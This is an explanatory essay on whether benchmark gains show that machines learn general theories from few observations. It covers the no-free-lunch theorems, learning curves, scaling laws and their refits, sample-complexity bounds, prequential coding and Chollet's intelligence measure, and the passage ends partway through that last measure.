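# Sample efficiency and generalisation benchmarks as evidence that machines learn broad theories from few observations

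## What it means to learn a general theory from few observations

Sample efficiency describes how few observations a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. Researchers in artificial intelligence care about it because data cost money and run out, and because a learner that needs only a handful of examples seems to have grasped something general about its task, while one that needs millions may only have stored them. Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems, have risen for decades. This could mean that machines now learn broad theories from little evidence, or only that they were trained on more data or on the test itself.

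### Basic terms

An observation is one unit of evidence, such as a labelled photograph, a measurement, or a move in a game together with its outcome. For text, the usual unit is the token, which is a word or piece of a word. A system learns from training data, and researchers then evaluate it on test data, which they try to keep out of training.

A system generalises when it gives right answers for cases that were not in its training data. If the same process produces the training and test cases, the system generalises within its training distribution, as when a classifier learns from photographs of cats and dogs and then labels new photographs from the same collection. If the test cases come from a different process, as pencil drawings of cats would, the test is out-of-distribution. Learning theory can bound a system's error on new cases from the same distribution, but *Aligning Generalisation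 Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) points out that no guarantees exist in general once the distribution changes. People cope with such changes rather well, which the paper attributes to common-sense expectations that evolution and experience have given them.

Such expectations are an example of a prior, which is whatever a learner brings to a task before its first observation, whether built in or learned earlier. A language model, a system that learns to predict the next token of a text, gets most of its prior from pre-training, an initial, general stage of training, usually on very large amounts of text. Developers can then fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of one task, which changes its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. In in-context learning, the examples go into the model's input and the parameters stay fixed, as *Efficiently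 Learning at Test-Time* (2024) explains. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that fine-tuning typically uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, whereas the input of the paper's own model, OpenAI's GPT-3, had room for 10 to 100.

A theory, in the sense that matters here, is a compact rule that explains the observations and gives correct answers for cases unlike them.

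### Five measurements and a sixth

Suppose someone times a pendulum at five lengths, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 metre, and records periods of 0.90, 1.27, 1.55, 1.79 and 2.01 seconds. A lookup table stores the five pairs and, for any length, returns the period of the nearest stored length. A curve-fitter finds the one polynomial of degree four or less that passes through all five points. A physicist proposes the law for small swings, T = 2π√(L/g), where T is the period, L the length and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. All three reproduce the measurements to the hundredth of a second.

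| Length | Lookup table | Fitted curve | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five measured lengths | matches | matches | matches |
| 0.75 m | 1.79 s | 1.73 s | 1.74 s |
| 4 m | 2.01 s | −75 s | 4.01 s |

At 0.75 metres, inside the range of the training data, the curve and the law give nearly the same period. At four metres, the curve gives a negative period and the table is wrong by half. A benchmark that draws its test cases from the same range as the training cases can therefore give a near-perfect score to a rule that is useless a short way outside that range.

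The law is also the most compact of the three. It needs one constant, while the curve needs five coefficients, as many as there were measurements, and the table grows with every entry. Because g is a physical quantity, the acceleration due to gravity, the law covers a pendulum on the Moon, where g is 1.62 m/s² and the one-metre period is 4.94 seconds. Probes for physical laws in trained models rely on this difference between a good fit and a law.

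### Why observations alone never select a theory

The measurement at four metres rules out the table and the curve, but not every alternative to the physicist's law. For example, all six measurements also fit a rule that the period follows the law up to five metres and stays constant beyond that. A seventh measurement at six metres would refute this rule, but it would not refute a similar rule with its break at seven metres. However many measurements the experimenter takes, infinitely many rules will fit them all and give different predictions for the next case.

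The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this problem its best-known form in the 1950s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* sets it out. Suppose every emerald examined before some time t was green. Call a thing "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. The emeralds examined so far are then all grue as well as green, so they support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But the grue hypothesis predicts that the first emerald examined after t will be blue.

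Whether a colour word needs a date in its definition depends on which words the speaker starts with. Goodman used this point to answer the objection that "grue" is defined with a date and "green" is not. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green) would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and otherwise bleen. Logic therefore favours neither language. Goodman's own solution relied on history. People have used "green" in many successful predictions and "grue" in none, so they prefer hypotheses that use "green", the entrenched word. This preference is a prior that does not come from the emeralds.

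Machine learning has a theorem on the same theme. David Wolpert published the first "no-free-lunch" results in the 1990s, among them *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. A simple version, for labels without noise, runs as follows. Let X be a finite set of possible inputs, and let a target function f give each input one of two labels. A learning algorithm receives the correct labels for some of the inputs, though not all, and returns a guess for every input. Count its errors only on the inputs outside the training set. Then average over all possible functions f, with equal weight on each. The result is:

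average error outside the training set = 1/2, for every learning algorithm.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses bowls of oatmeal to show that no learner beats chance on unseen cases when all possibilities count equally. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tasted six of them and must guess whether each of the other two is tasty. Those two bowls have four possible combinations of answers. Any guess gets both bowls right in one combination, one right in two, and neither right in the last, so its average error is a half. Wolpert's full version allows for noisy labels and reaches the same conclusion.

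Averaged over all possible targets, cross-validation performs only as well as anti-cross-validation. Cross-validation, the standard practice, holds back part of the data and chooses whichever method does best on it, while anti-cross-validation chooses whichever does worst.

How much this matters depends on whether the equal weights are justified. Critics replied early on that if every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, nobody can learn anything, because past cases carry no information about new ones. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says he never recommended the uniform distribution as a description of reality. He treats it as a tool, and holds that anyone who prefers one algorithm must argue that the actual distribution of problems suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this misplaces the burden of proof, because Wolpert has not justified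 the uniform weights on which his claim of equivalence depends.

They do accept a weaker statement, which needs no average, that for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) has since given a computer-checked proof of a textbook version. The weaker statement is enough here. A learner that reaches right answers about new cases from few observations must rank rules that fit those observations equally well, and the observations cannot supply the ranking. It needs a prior that suits the world it is in. The physicist with the pendulum had such a prior, consisting of a preference for simple formulas and a value of g already known from falling stones.

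### How minds get so much from so little

In their review *How to Grow a Mind*, the cognitive scientists Tenenbaum, Kemp and colleagues (2011) asked how human minds learn so much from so little data. Two-year-olds learn to use a word such as "horse" from a few examples, and children infer causes from too few events to compute even a reliable correlation. The review's answer starts from the conclusion of the no-free-lunch theorems: if the mind goes beyond the data, it must get the missing information from another source. Psychologists call that source constraints, machine learning researchers call it inductive bias and statisticians call it priors.

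Tenenbaum and colleagues went further and made a claim about its form. People, they argued, hold structured and abstract theories, such as a tree of living kinds or the general rule that diseases cause symptoms. These theories decide which hypotheses a learner considers in the first place. Bayes's rule then does the weighing:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

The probability of a hypothesis h after seeing data d is proportional to how probable h makes d, times how plausible h was beforehand. Suppose a child hears "horse" three times, each time for a different kind of horse. These three examples are enough to favour the meaning "horse" over broader and narrower ones. "Animal" predicts the examples poorly, because if animals outnumbered horses ten to one, three random animals would all be horses only once in a thousand times. "All horses except Clydesdales" predicts them well, but it was implausible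 beforehand because words rarely pick out such odd categories.

Assuming structure can greatly reduce the number of hypotheses a learner has to consider. Tenenbaum and colleagues give two examples. Twenty objects can form 2²⁰ categories, over a million, but only 19 if categories must be branches of one particular binary tree. In a medical example, 16 variables might cause one another in about 10⁴⁶ ways. The rule that links run only from diseases to symptoms cuts this to roughly 10²³, and knowing which variables are diseases cuts it to 10¹⁸.

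The review also reports a simulation of how the abstract rule can itself be learned. A program without any general framework needed data from 1,000 patients to recover the true network of 6 diseases and 10 symptoms, and at 80 patients it still inferred spurious links. A second program could also learn a framework, which divided the variables into classes with a typical direction of influence. It found the two classes from 20 patients, without being told that there were two, and had the network almost right at 80. It learned the general rule early because every patient provides evidence about it, whereas only some patients provide evidence about any particular link. Tenenbaum and colleagues call this "the blessing of abstraction".

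The simulation shows that a learner can acquire a useful prior and benefit from it on the same data. It does not escape the theorem, because the second program still had a higher-level prior in favour of variables that fall into classes, as the simulated diseases did. A narrow set of hypotheses helps only if the truth is in or near it. The researchers also conceded that richer theories, such as a child's grasp of physics or of other minds, seem to need something as expressive as a programming language, and that nobody knew how to keep learning under control in that case. In his 2011 lecture *How to Grow a Mind*, Tenenbaum put young children far ahead of the machines of the time.

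### Four causes of a higher score

If a new system beats an old one on a benchmark, it may have learned more from each observation, or it may have had more relevant data beforehand. Its score may also be partly due to contamination, where the training data contains test items or close copies, or to selection, where developers try many versions and keep whichever scores best on the test. Or it may have used more computation at test time, or a better harness, which is the software around a model that supplies its inputs, memory and tools. Each explanation predicts a different result when both systems are given a new test.

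| Cause of the higher score | New items, same kind of task | New kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| More learned from each observation | The gain stays | The gain stays, and the system needs fewer examples |
| More relevant data beforehand | The gain stays | The gain fades with distance from the added data |
| Contamination or selection on the test | The gain shrinks or vanishes | The gain vanishes |
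| More computation or a better harness | The gain stays until both systems get the same budget and software | The same, though a harness built for one task may not transfer |

These predictions are for pure cases, and real systems mix them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) worried most about the role of earlier data. He argued that experimenters can use unlimited priors or training data to give a system any level of skill they like, which hides how well the system itself generalises. He also noticed that a task can be new to a system but familiar to its developers, who then build their own knowledge of it into the program. A strict test of generalisation therefore requires a task that is new to both.

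Contamination can easily happen by accident, because pre-training data and many tests both come from the web. Brown and colleagues searched for overlaps and concluded that they had little effect on most of GPT-3's results, but starred or withheld results on a few datasets where the scores might be inflated. Selection can inflate scores even without contamination. If a laboratory tries fifty variants and reports the best, some of the margin is luck and will disappear on new test items. Tuning to a test's format is harder to detect, because the gains persist on new items in the same format and disappear only when the task changes.

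Computation is difficult to account for because a system can use it to learn more from each observation. *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* (2025) gives an example with TabPFN, a pre-trained model that classifies rows of a table after seeing labelled rows in its input. With some extra training on those labelled rows at test time, TabPFN did almost as well from 200 examples as it did from 1,000 without the extra training. That is a fivefold gain in sample efficiency, which is a real benefit to anyone short of data. But if a comparison reported only the two scores, readers could not tell whether the gain came from a better learner or from more computation.

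The shape of an improvement might distinguish better learning from better preparation, since stored knowledge helps from the first example and better learning shows as more examples arrive. In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the second pattern in language models that pause at intervals to reprocess the text they have just read. Trained on the same number of tokens as an ordinary model, the pausing models predicted worse at the start of an input, where stored knowledge counts most, and better later on. On unfamiliar code, they matched the ordinary model with 2.1 to 2.4 times fewer tokens of context. They also took two to four times as much computation to train, so the models were matched on the amount of training data but not on computation.

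The shape is suggestive at best, because pre-training can also teach a model how to use examples. Brown and colleagues could not say whether GPT-3 learned a task from the examples in its input or recognised one it had learned in pre-training. The ability to translate between languages must come from pre-training, while the ability to unscramble words or use nonsense words seems more likely to be learned from the examples.

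### Efficiency in training and efficiency afterwards

The same model can look sample-inefficient or efficient depending on whether its pre-training data is counted. GPT-3 was pre-trained on 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Lee and colleagues cite 1.4 billion tokens as a generous estimate of the language a person encounters in ten years, which is less than a two-hundredth of GPT-3's total. Once pre-trained, though, GPT-3 could use a newly invented word in a sentence after seeing a single definition.

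The first count measures training-time sample efficiency, which includes all the training data. The second measures test-time sample efficiency, the number of observations an already trained system needs to master a new task. Brown and colleagues drew this distinction about their own model, GPT-3, which was poor by the first measure and good by the second. The distinction also applies outside language, for example in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes pre-trained agents that handle new tasks with fixed parameters and need fewer trials than standard algorithms, which must adjust their parameters as they go.

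The two quantities are connected, because pre-training supplies the prior that makes quick learning possible later. Comparing GPT-3's single definition with the thousands of examples an untrained network would need leaves out most of the data GPT-3 learned from. The same problem arises with human adults, who come to any test with decades of experience and whatever evolution gave them. Chollet proposed skill-acquisition efficiency to try to account for both prior experience and innate knowledge.

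As of late 2026, Lee and colleagues still describe language models as many orders of magnitude less efficient than people in pre-training, and much better, though not yet equal to people, when they learn from context. Direct comparisons with people are few and small. In *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025), eight students played twenty rounds of Twenty Questions, and all of them finished with a higher total reward than Claude, the best of the models. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and covered only one game, and newer models have since replaced those of mid-2025.

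## Learning curves and how sample efficiency is calculated

A learning curve plots a system's performance against the number of observations it has learned from. To build one, an experimenter draws training sets of increasing size, say 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, trains a fresh copy of the system on each, and measures each copy's error on the same test set. Repeating this with new random draws shows how much the points vary by chance. The horizontal axis usually counts training examples, so the curve shows training-time sample efficiency. If it counts the examples in a pre-trained model's input instead, the curve shows test-time sample efficiency.

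A typical learning curve has three parts. With very few examples, the system does little better than guessing. Error then falls steadily as the amount of data grows, until the curve levels off at an error that more data cannot remove, because the outcomes are partly random. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) calls the last two parts the power-law region and the irreducible region.

### Equal data or equal performance

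Suppose that after 10,000 examples system A gets 10% of the test cases wrong and system B gets 5% wrong. This is the vertical reading of the two curves, which compares performance at equal data. The horizontal reading compares the data needed for equal performance. If A's curve comes down to 5% only at 160,000 examples, A needs 16 times as much data as B. That number is the data-equivalence factor:

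factor at error e = (examples A needs to reach e) / (examples B needs to reach e)

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) use the same ratio for language models and call it data efficiency. They fit a curve to the baseline method's results and use it to estimate how much data the baseline would need to match the new method. The ratio measures sample efficiency directly, but it depends on the fitted curve. If nobody has trained A on 160,000 examples, the factor of 16 is an extrapolation.

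### Changes of constant and changes of exponent

In the middle region, many curves roughly follow a power law:

error = c + b·n^(−β)

Here n is the number of examples, c is the error that remains however much data there is, b sets the height of the curve and the exponent β sets how fast it falls. After subtracting c, the curve becomes a straight line with slope −β on axes where each step multiplies the value by ten, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows. Solving for n gives the data needed for any target:

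n = (b / (error − c))^(1/β)

If c = 0 and β = 0.25, halving b divides the required n by 2⁴, so the better learner needs one-sixteenth as many examples at every error level. If b = 1 instead for both learners, the effect of a higher β depends on the target error. To reach 10% error, a learner with β = 0.25 needs 10,000 examples and one with β = 0.5 needs 100, or 100 times fewer. To reach 1% error, the first needs 100 million and the second 10,000, or 10,000 times fewer.

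A third kind of advantage is a head start. Suppose a learner with the original curve has already seen 9,000 relevant examples that nobody counted. The table gives the number of counted examples each learner needs, with the data-equivalence factor in brackets.

| Target error | Original learner | Head start of 9,000 | b halved | β raised to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 (10×) | 625 (16×) | 100 (100×) |
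| 5% | 160,000 | 151,000 (1.06×) | 10,000 (16×) | 400 (400×) |
| 1% | 100,000,000 | 99,991,000 (1.0001×) | 6,250,000 (16×) | 10,000 (10,000×) |

The head start helps a lot at 10% error but hardly at all at 1%. The halved constant halves the error at any amount of data, but it doesn't necessarily indicate a better learner. Because 0.5·n^(−0.25) equals (16n)^(−0.25), the learner behaves as if each example counted 16 times, and cleaner labels or fewer duplicates could have the same effect. Multiplying the data by a fixed factor cannot reproduce a higher exponent. A learner with a higher exponent cuts its error by a larger factor with each tenfold increase in data, as one would expect if it had found a better way to generalise. A change of exponent is therefore stronger evidence of a better learner than a change of constant.

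A difference in exponents is strong evidence only if both learners face the same data, because exponents also depend on the domain. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, reports that one large set of experiments with neural networks found values of β between 0.07 and 0.35, depending mostly on the domain. Halving the error requires about seven times as much data when β is 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much when it is 0.07, so data-equivalence factors from different domains are not comparable. The review also describes the power law as only a good candidate, since few studies had tested it against other formulas.

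Improvements in method have rarely changed the exponent. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), the source of that range, reports that improvements such as deeper networks moved the curves down without making them steeper. Its researchers had found nothing that affected the exponent. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted statistical models to published results and also attributed little of the progress to changed exponents. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found one probable exception. When they trained small language models, the transformer, the design behind today's models, had a steeper curve than the LSTM, an older kind of network. Undoing several later improvements to the transformer barely changed its slope. However, they plotted these curves against computation, so the result does not establish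 that the transformer's curve is steeper when plotted against the amount of data.

Researchers still disagree about whether the exponent can change. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the mathematics of the transformer's output step fixes the data exponent near one third, whatever the details of the text, and that only the constants vary. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, raised an exponent from 0.12 to 0.31 by replacing ordinary gradient descent with a more elaborate method, in a simplified model that learns from fixed random features. Their exponent describes gains from a larger model, not from more data, and whether the effect carries over to large language models is an open question.

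### What an infinitely large model would save

Language models get better with more text and also with more parameters, so a large model can reach a given performance with less text than a small one. How far can this go? The usual answer starts from a formula by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted

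L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite model and finite data. The researchers used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computation. The formula is now named after Chinchilla.

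The derivation takes four steps.

1. Training costs about 6ND arithmetic operations. For a fixed cost, the loss is lowest where a small shift from data to parameters no longer helps, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
2. At that point the model-size term is β/α times the data term, so the loss above E is (1 + β/α)·B/D^β.
3. Let the model grow without limit. Its size term vanishes, and it can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data D′, for which B/D′^β = (1 + β/α)·B/D^β.
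4. Rearranging gives the saving, D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

The constants A, B and E drop out of the calculation. With the original exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, an infinitely large model would need less text by a factor of 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5, which is still more than a tenth of the text.

The original fit was faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure, and found that the formula with its printed constants did not fit them. The fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and rounding in the printed constants added to the error. The published uncertainty ranges were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected exponents are 0.3478 and 0.3658, which lower the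 saving to 7.1 times. For Chinchilla, that would mean about 200 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted a single exponent of 0.353 for both terms, which also gives 7.1, and the one-third exponents of Liu and Gore give exactly 8. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the choice between them made no real difference to the fitted constants.

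Work from 2026 questions the formula itself. Because it adds the two terms, it implies that extra data help a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this is false in two sets of training runs, their own and an earlier one called Farseer. The errors were largest for big models with little data and small models with a lot. They raised the sum to a power k:

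L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

The best values of k were between 0.31 and 0.45. The new formula predicted runs outside the fitted range better, and errors on one set of held-out large runs fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. The power k cancels out of the derivation above, so the same expression for the saving applies to the new exponents.

| Fit | α | β | Data saved by an infinite model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5× |
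| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1× |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7× |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7× |

The older additive formula, fitted to the same two sets of runs, gives savings of about 14 and 8 times. The choice of formula can therefore matter more than the 2024 correction. Still, none of these fits for language models gives a saving close to a hundredfold. Under the additive formula, the saving stays below e^(1/α) however small β is, and this limit is about 19 for α = 0.34.

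The essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* uses this calculation, with the result rounded to ten, to argue that people must be on a different curve because they learn language from thousands to millions of times less data than models. With the revised constants, the argument still holds for changes in model size, but it does not cover other ways of training, which could change the constants or the exponents.

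Estimates for an infinite model also extrapolate far beyond the measured runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the original formula to runs that used little computation and tested it on runs that used up to 50 times as much. The formula predicted the larger runs poorly, although it described the full set of runs well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched four published sets of runs for alternative constants that fit at least as well as the standard ones. At 300 times the computation of the largest training run, the alternatives gave estimates of the computation needed to reach the same loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146.

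Exponents are hard to estimate because a change in the exponent can offset a change in the floor. In *Predict before you train* (2026), which applies the formula to particle physics, the floor could range from 0 to about 0.2 with little effect on the quality of the fit, because the data exponent shifted to compensate. Liu and Gore's one-third exponents fit the Farseer runs well, but the formula of Videau and colleagues gives an exponent of only β·k, about 0.16, for a very large model's loss on the same runs. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) suggests replacing the formula with a neural network that fits the relation between size, data and loss. This may predict loss better within the measured range, but it gives no exponent to compare.

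### How many examples are enough

Learning theory can sometimes say how many examples will suffice before anyone trains anything. Suppose a learner chooses from a finite set H of rules, one of which is correct, and returns any rule that agrees with all the examples. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |H|·e^(−εm). To keep this below a small number δ, the learner needs

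m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner has a 95% chance of returning a rule that is right at least 90% of the time. For this, 169 examples are enough if H contains 2²⁰ rules (about a million), and 724 are enough if it contains 2¹⁰⁰.

The formula gives the number of examples that a prior saves. Cutting the set from 2¹⁰⁰ rules to 2²⁰ before seeing any data, without losing the correct one, saves 555 examples, or about seven for every halving. Unlike the saving from a head start of relevant examples, this saving grows as the target gets stricter. If ε is cut to 0.01, each halving saves about 69 examples.

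For large neural networks, the bound is too loose to be useful. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, list an image classifier whose parameters take up at least 428 million bits. If every setting of those bits counts as a rule, the bound is about three billion labelled images. The classifier was trained on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, and got 92.9% of the test images right. The bound still holds, because it gives a sufficient number of examples and not the minimum, but it is about 60,000 times the number the classifier used.

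The bound is loose because it treats all parameter settings alike. Some settings reproduce completely random labels, and Blier and Ollivier point out that image classification networks can learn such labels perfectly. When the labels do follow a pattern, training tends to end in settings that generalise, and this tendency is a prior that the count of rules leaves out. A refined bound includes this prior by assigning every rule a code in advance, with shorter codes for the rules the learner favours. It replaces ln|H| with ln 2 times the code length in bits of the rule the learner ends up with, so even a huge network gets a useful guarantee if the rule it learned has a short code.

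### Adding up the surprise

Writing out a network's parameters is a poor way to describe what it has learned. Prequential coding, which the statistician Philip Dawid introduced in 1984, avoids this. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have a pile of images, that only Alice has the labels, and that she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Both run the same learning program. The program predicts the first label, Alice sends whatever Bob needs to correct the prediction, both train on the result, and the program predicts the next one. If it gave the correct label probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits, a quantity also known as surprise. The prequential description length is the total:

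description length = −log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − … − log₂ pₙ

The model predicts each label before training on it, so memorising past labels does not help. The total code length is the area under a learning curve with surprise on the vertical axis. A model that learns quickly soon predicts new labels well, which keeps its code short.

In a small example, two learners watch someone draw seven balls from a bag, all of them red. The first learner only counts, and gives red the probability (red balls so far + 1)/(balls so far + 2). The second starts with a prior that gives probability one half to the theory that all balls in the bag have the same colour, with red and blue equally likely, and one half to the theory that each draw is a coin toss. It then updates by Bayes's rule. The table shows each learner's log loss on each ball, in bits.

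| Ball | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 3.00 |
| One-colour prior | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.98 |

Guessing at random takes 7 bits, so both learners found the pattern, and the second found it faster. If the fourth ball is blue instead, the counting learner's total rises to 5.8 bits. The other learner must drop its one-colour theory, and its total rises to 8 bits, which is worse than guessing, because its prior did not suit this bag.

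Blier and Ollivier tried the method on real networks. Sending the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits takes 199,000 bits without a model and 4,100 with their best network. For the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the figures are 166,000 and 45,300. By this measure, what the networks learned can be described compactly, even though they have millions of parameters. An older technique, which encodes the parameters with limited precision, needed 22,200 bits for the digits and 89,000 for CIFAR-10.

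Part of the total comes from randomness that no learner could remove. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) subtracts the code length of the same labels under the final trained model and treats the rest, the area between the curve and its final level, as the description length of the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of this idea, in which a closely related quantity is an upper bound on the length of a code for the trained parameters. But the code is relative to the learning program, so a program with a lot of built-in knowledge can produce a complicated model from a short code.

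An exact calculation requires retraining the network after every item, so in practice researchers retrain after blocks of items. If a language model sees its training text only once, they can use the ordinary record of training loss instead, because the model predicts each batch before training on it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) recommends this method but warns that the estimate is crude and not rigorous.

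The method can also be unfair to learners that start slowly. In Blier and Ollivier's tests on CIFAR-10, one large network predicted new labels better than chance after 1,000 images, but its early mistakes had added so much to its running total that the total fell below that of random guessing only after 5,000. Switching between models as the data grow largely solves the problem.

### How these numbers go wrong

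A single data-equivalence factor can mislead when two learning curves have different slopes, because the factor then depends on the target chosen. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer reached one level of loss with 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM and a lower level with 29 times less. A researcher could get a larger factor by choosing a more demanding target, so a fair report gives the factor at several levels or shows both curves. Prequential description length needs no target, but it depends on where the data stop, because early performance counts for more in a short run than in a long one.

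Poorly tuned baselines inflate the factor too. Kim and colleagues trained language models on a fixed 200 million tokens and reported a method 5.17 times as data-efficient as standard practice. A factor of 2.29 came from tuning the ordinary method properly, mainly by strengthening weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, to as much as 30 times its usual value. If they had compared the full method only with the untuned baseline, this gain would have been attributed to the new idea. The right settings also change with the amount of data. According to *The Shape of Learning Curves*, experimenters have to tune a network and choose its size again for each training set, or the points deviate from the power law.

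Repeated passes over the data make the horizontal axis ambiguous. A model trained on the same 100 million tokens four times has processed 400 million tokens, but only 100 million distinct ones. Sample efficiency should be calculated from the 100 million, with the extra passes counted as computation. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed a single pass, although Chinchilla was trained on its copy of Wikipedia 3.4 times. Later formulas, which *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews, replace D with an effective amount of data that grows more slowly with each repetition. Even these can be too optimistic, because Kim and colleagues found that, with standard settings, too many passes or too many parameters made the loss rise again. With those settings, the loss that the Chinchilla formula predicts for an infinitely large model would therefore be unreachable, even with unlimited computation.

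Nearly all these curves use test cases from the same source as the training data, which is their most serious weakness as evidence about broad theories. Such a curve could not distinguish the pendulum's fitted polynomial from the physicist's law. The finite-hypothesis bound also covers only cases from the same source as the examples. Kim and colleagues tested their models on three sets of questions they had not used during development, and the models with lower loss made fewer mistakes there too. This supports using loss as a measure, but those were ordinary school-type questions, not cases governed by a new process.

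Of the four causes of a higher score, a learning curve can rule out more relevant earlier data if both systems start untrained and learn from the same examples. It can rule out contamination and selection if nobody has trained or tuned on the test items, and extra computation if the experimenter matches the compute budgets at every point. Pre-trained models do not meet the first condition. For them, a data-equivalence factor that shrinks towards one as the target gets stricter suggests a benefit from earlier data, but a constant or growing factor does not exclude one. A prequential code cannot exclude it either, and a model that had already seen the labels would produce the shortest code.

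## Adjusting a score for prior knowledge and experience

A learning curve does not account for what a system knew before the first example. Chollet proposed a measure that does, defining intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. By this definition, two systems with the same test score can differ greatly in intelligence if one needed much more prior knowledge or experience to reach it.

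### Buying skill

Developers can give a system skill by building in knowledge, as engineers did with IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, or by supplying data. Chollet imagines a lookup table, like the one for the pendulum, that stores game situations with the right action for each. With unlimited data, the table could master any video game, because every situation would have a close match. The extra entries would not make it generalise any further, because that is determined by the rule for finding the most similar entry.

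He viewed modern game-playing systems similarly. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players, but it handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When the public could play against it, players below champion level took only days to find reliable ways to win.

Skill at a task is better evidence of general ability in a person than in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, probably with abilities that would also help them learn other things. A machine may have reached the same level by a method that is useless for other tasks.

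### The parts of the definition

In Chollet's scheme, a task is a source of situations and a rule for scoring responses to them. The learner, which he calls the intelligent system, produces a skill program that generates the responses. For a neural network, the learner is the training procedure and the network's starting state, and the skill program is the trained network. The curriculum is the series of situations, with feedback, that the learner receives during training. The skill program is then frozen and tested on new situations, and it solves the task if its average score reaches a set threshold.

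To compare what a system knew with what it learned, Chollet measured both using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string of symbols. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A long record of coin tosses usually has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Relative complexity, written H(a | b), is the length of the shortest program that produces a when given b as input. It is small if b already contains most of a.

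Let S be the shortest program that solves the task at the required level. Priors are the share of S that the system supplies before any training:

P = (H(S) − H(S | initial system)) / H(S)

Only knowledge relevant to the task counts towards P, so a chess program that also stores a cookery book has almost the same P for chess as one that does not.

Each training step may offer relevant information that the system does not yet have. Experience, E, is the total of this information over all steps, divided by H(S). If a fast learner absorbs everything useful in ten steps, the next ninety add nothing to its E, whereas all hundred count for a slow learner that needs them. Since the same fact can count again until the system absorbs it, a slow learner's E can exceed 1.

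Generalisation difficulty is about the gap between training and test. Let R be the shortest program that does perfectly on the training situations. Then

GD = H(S | R) / H(S)

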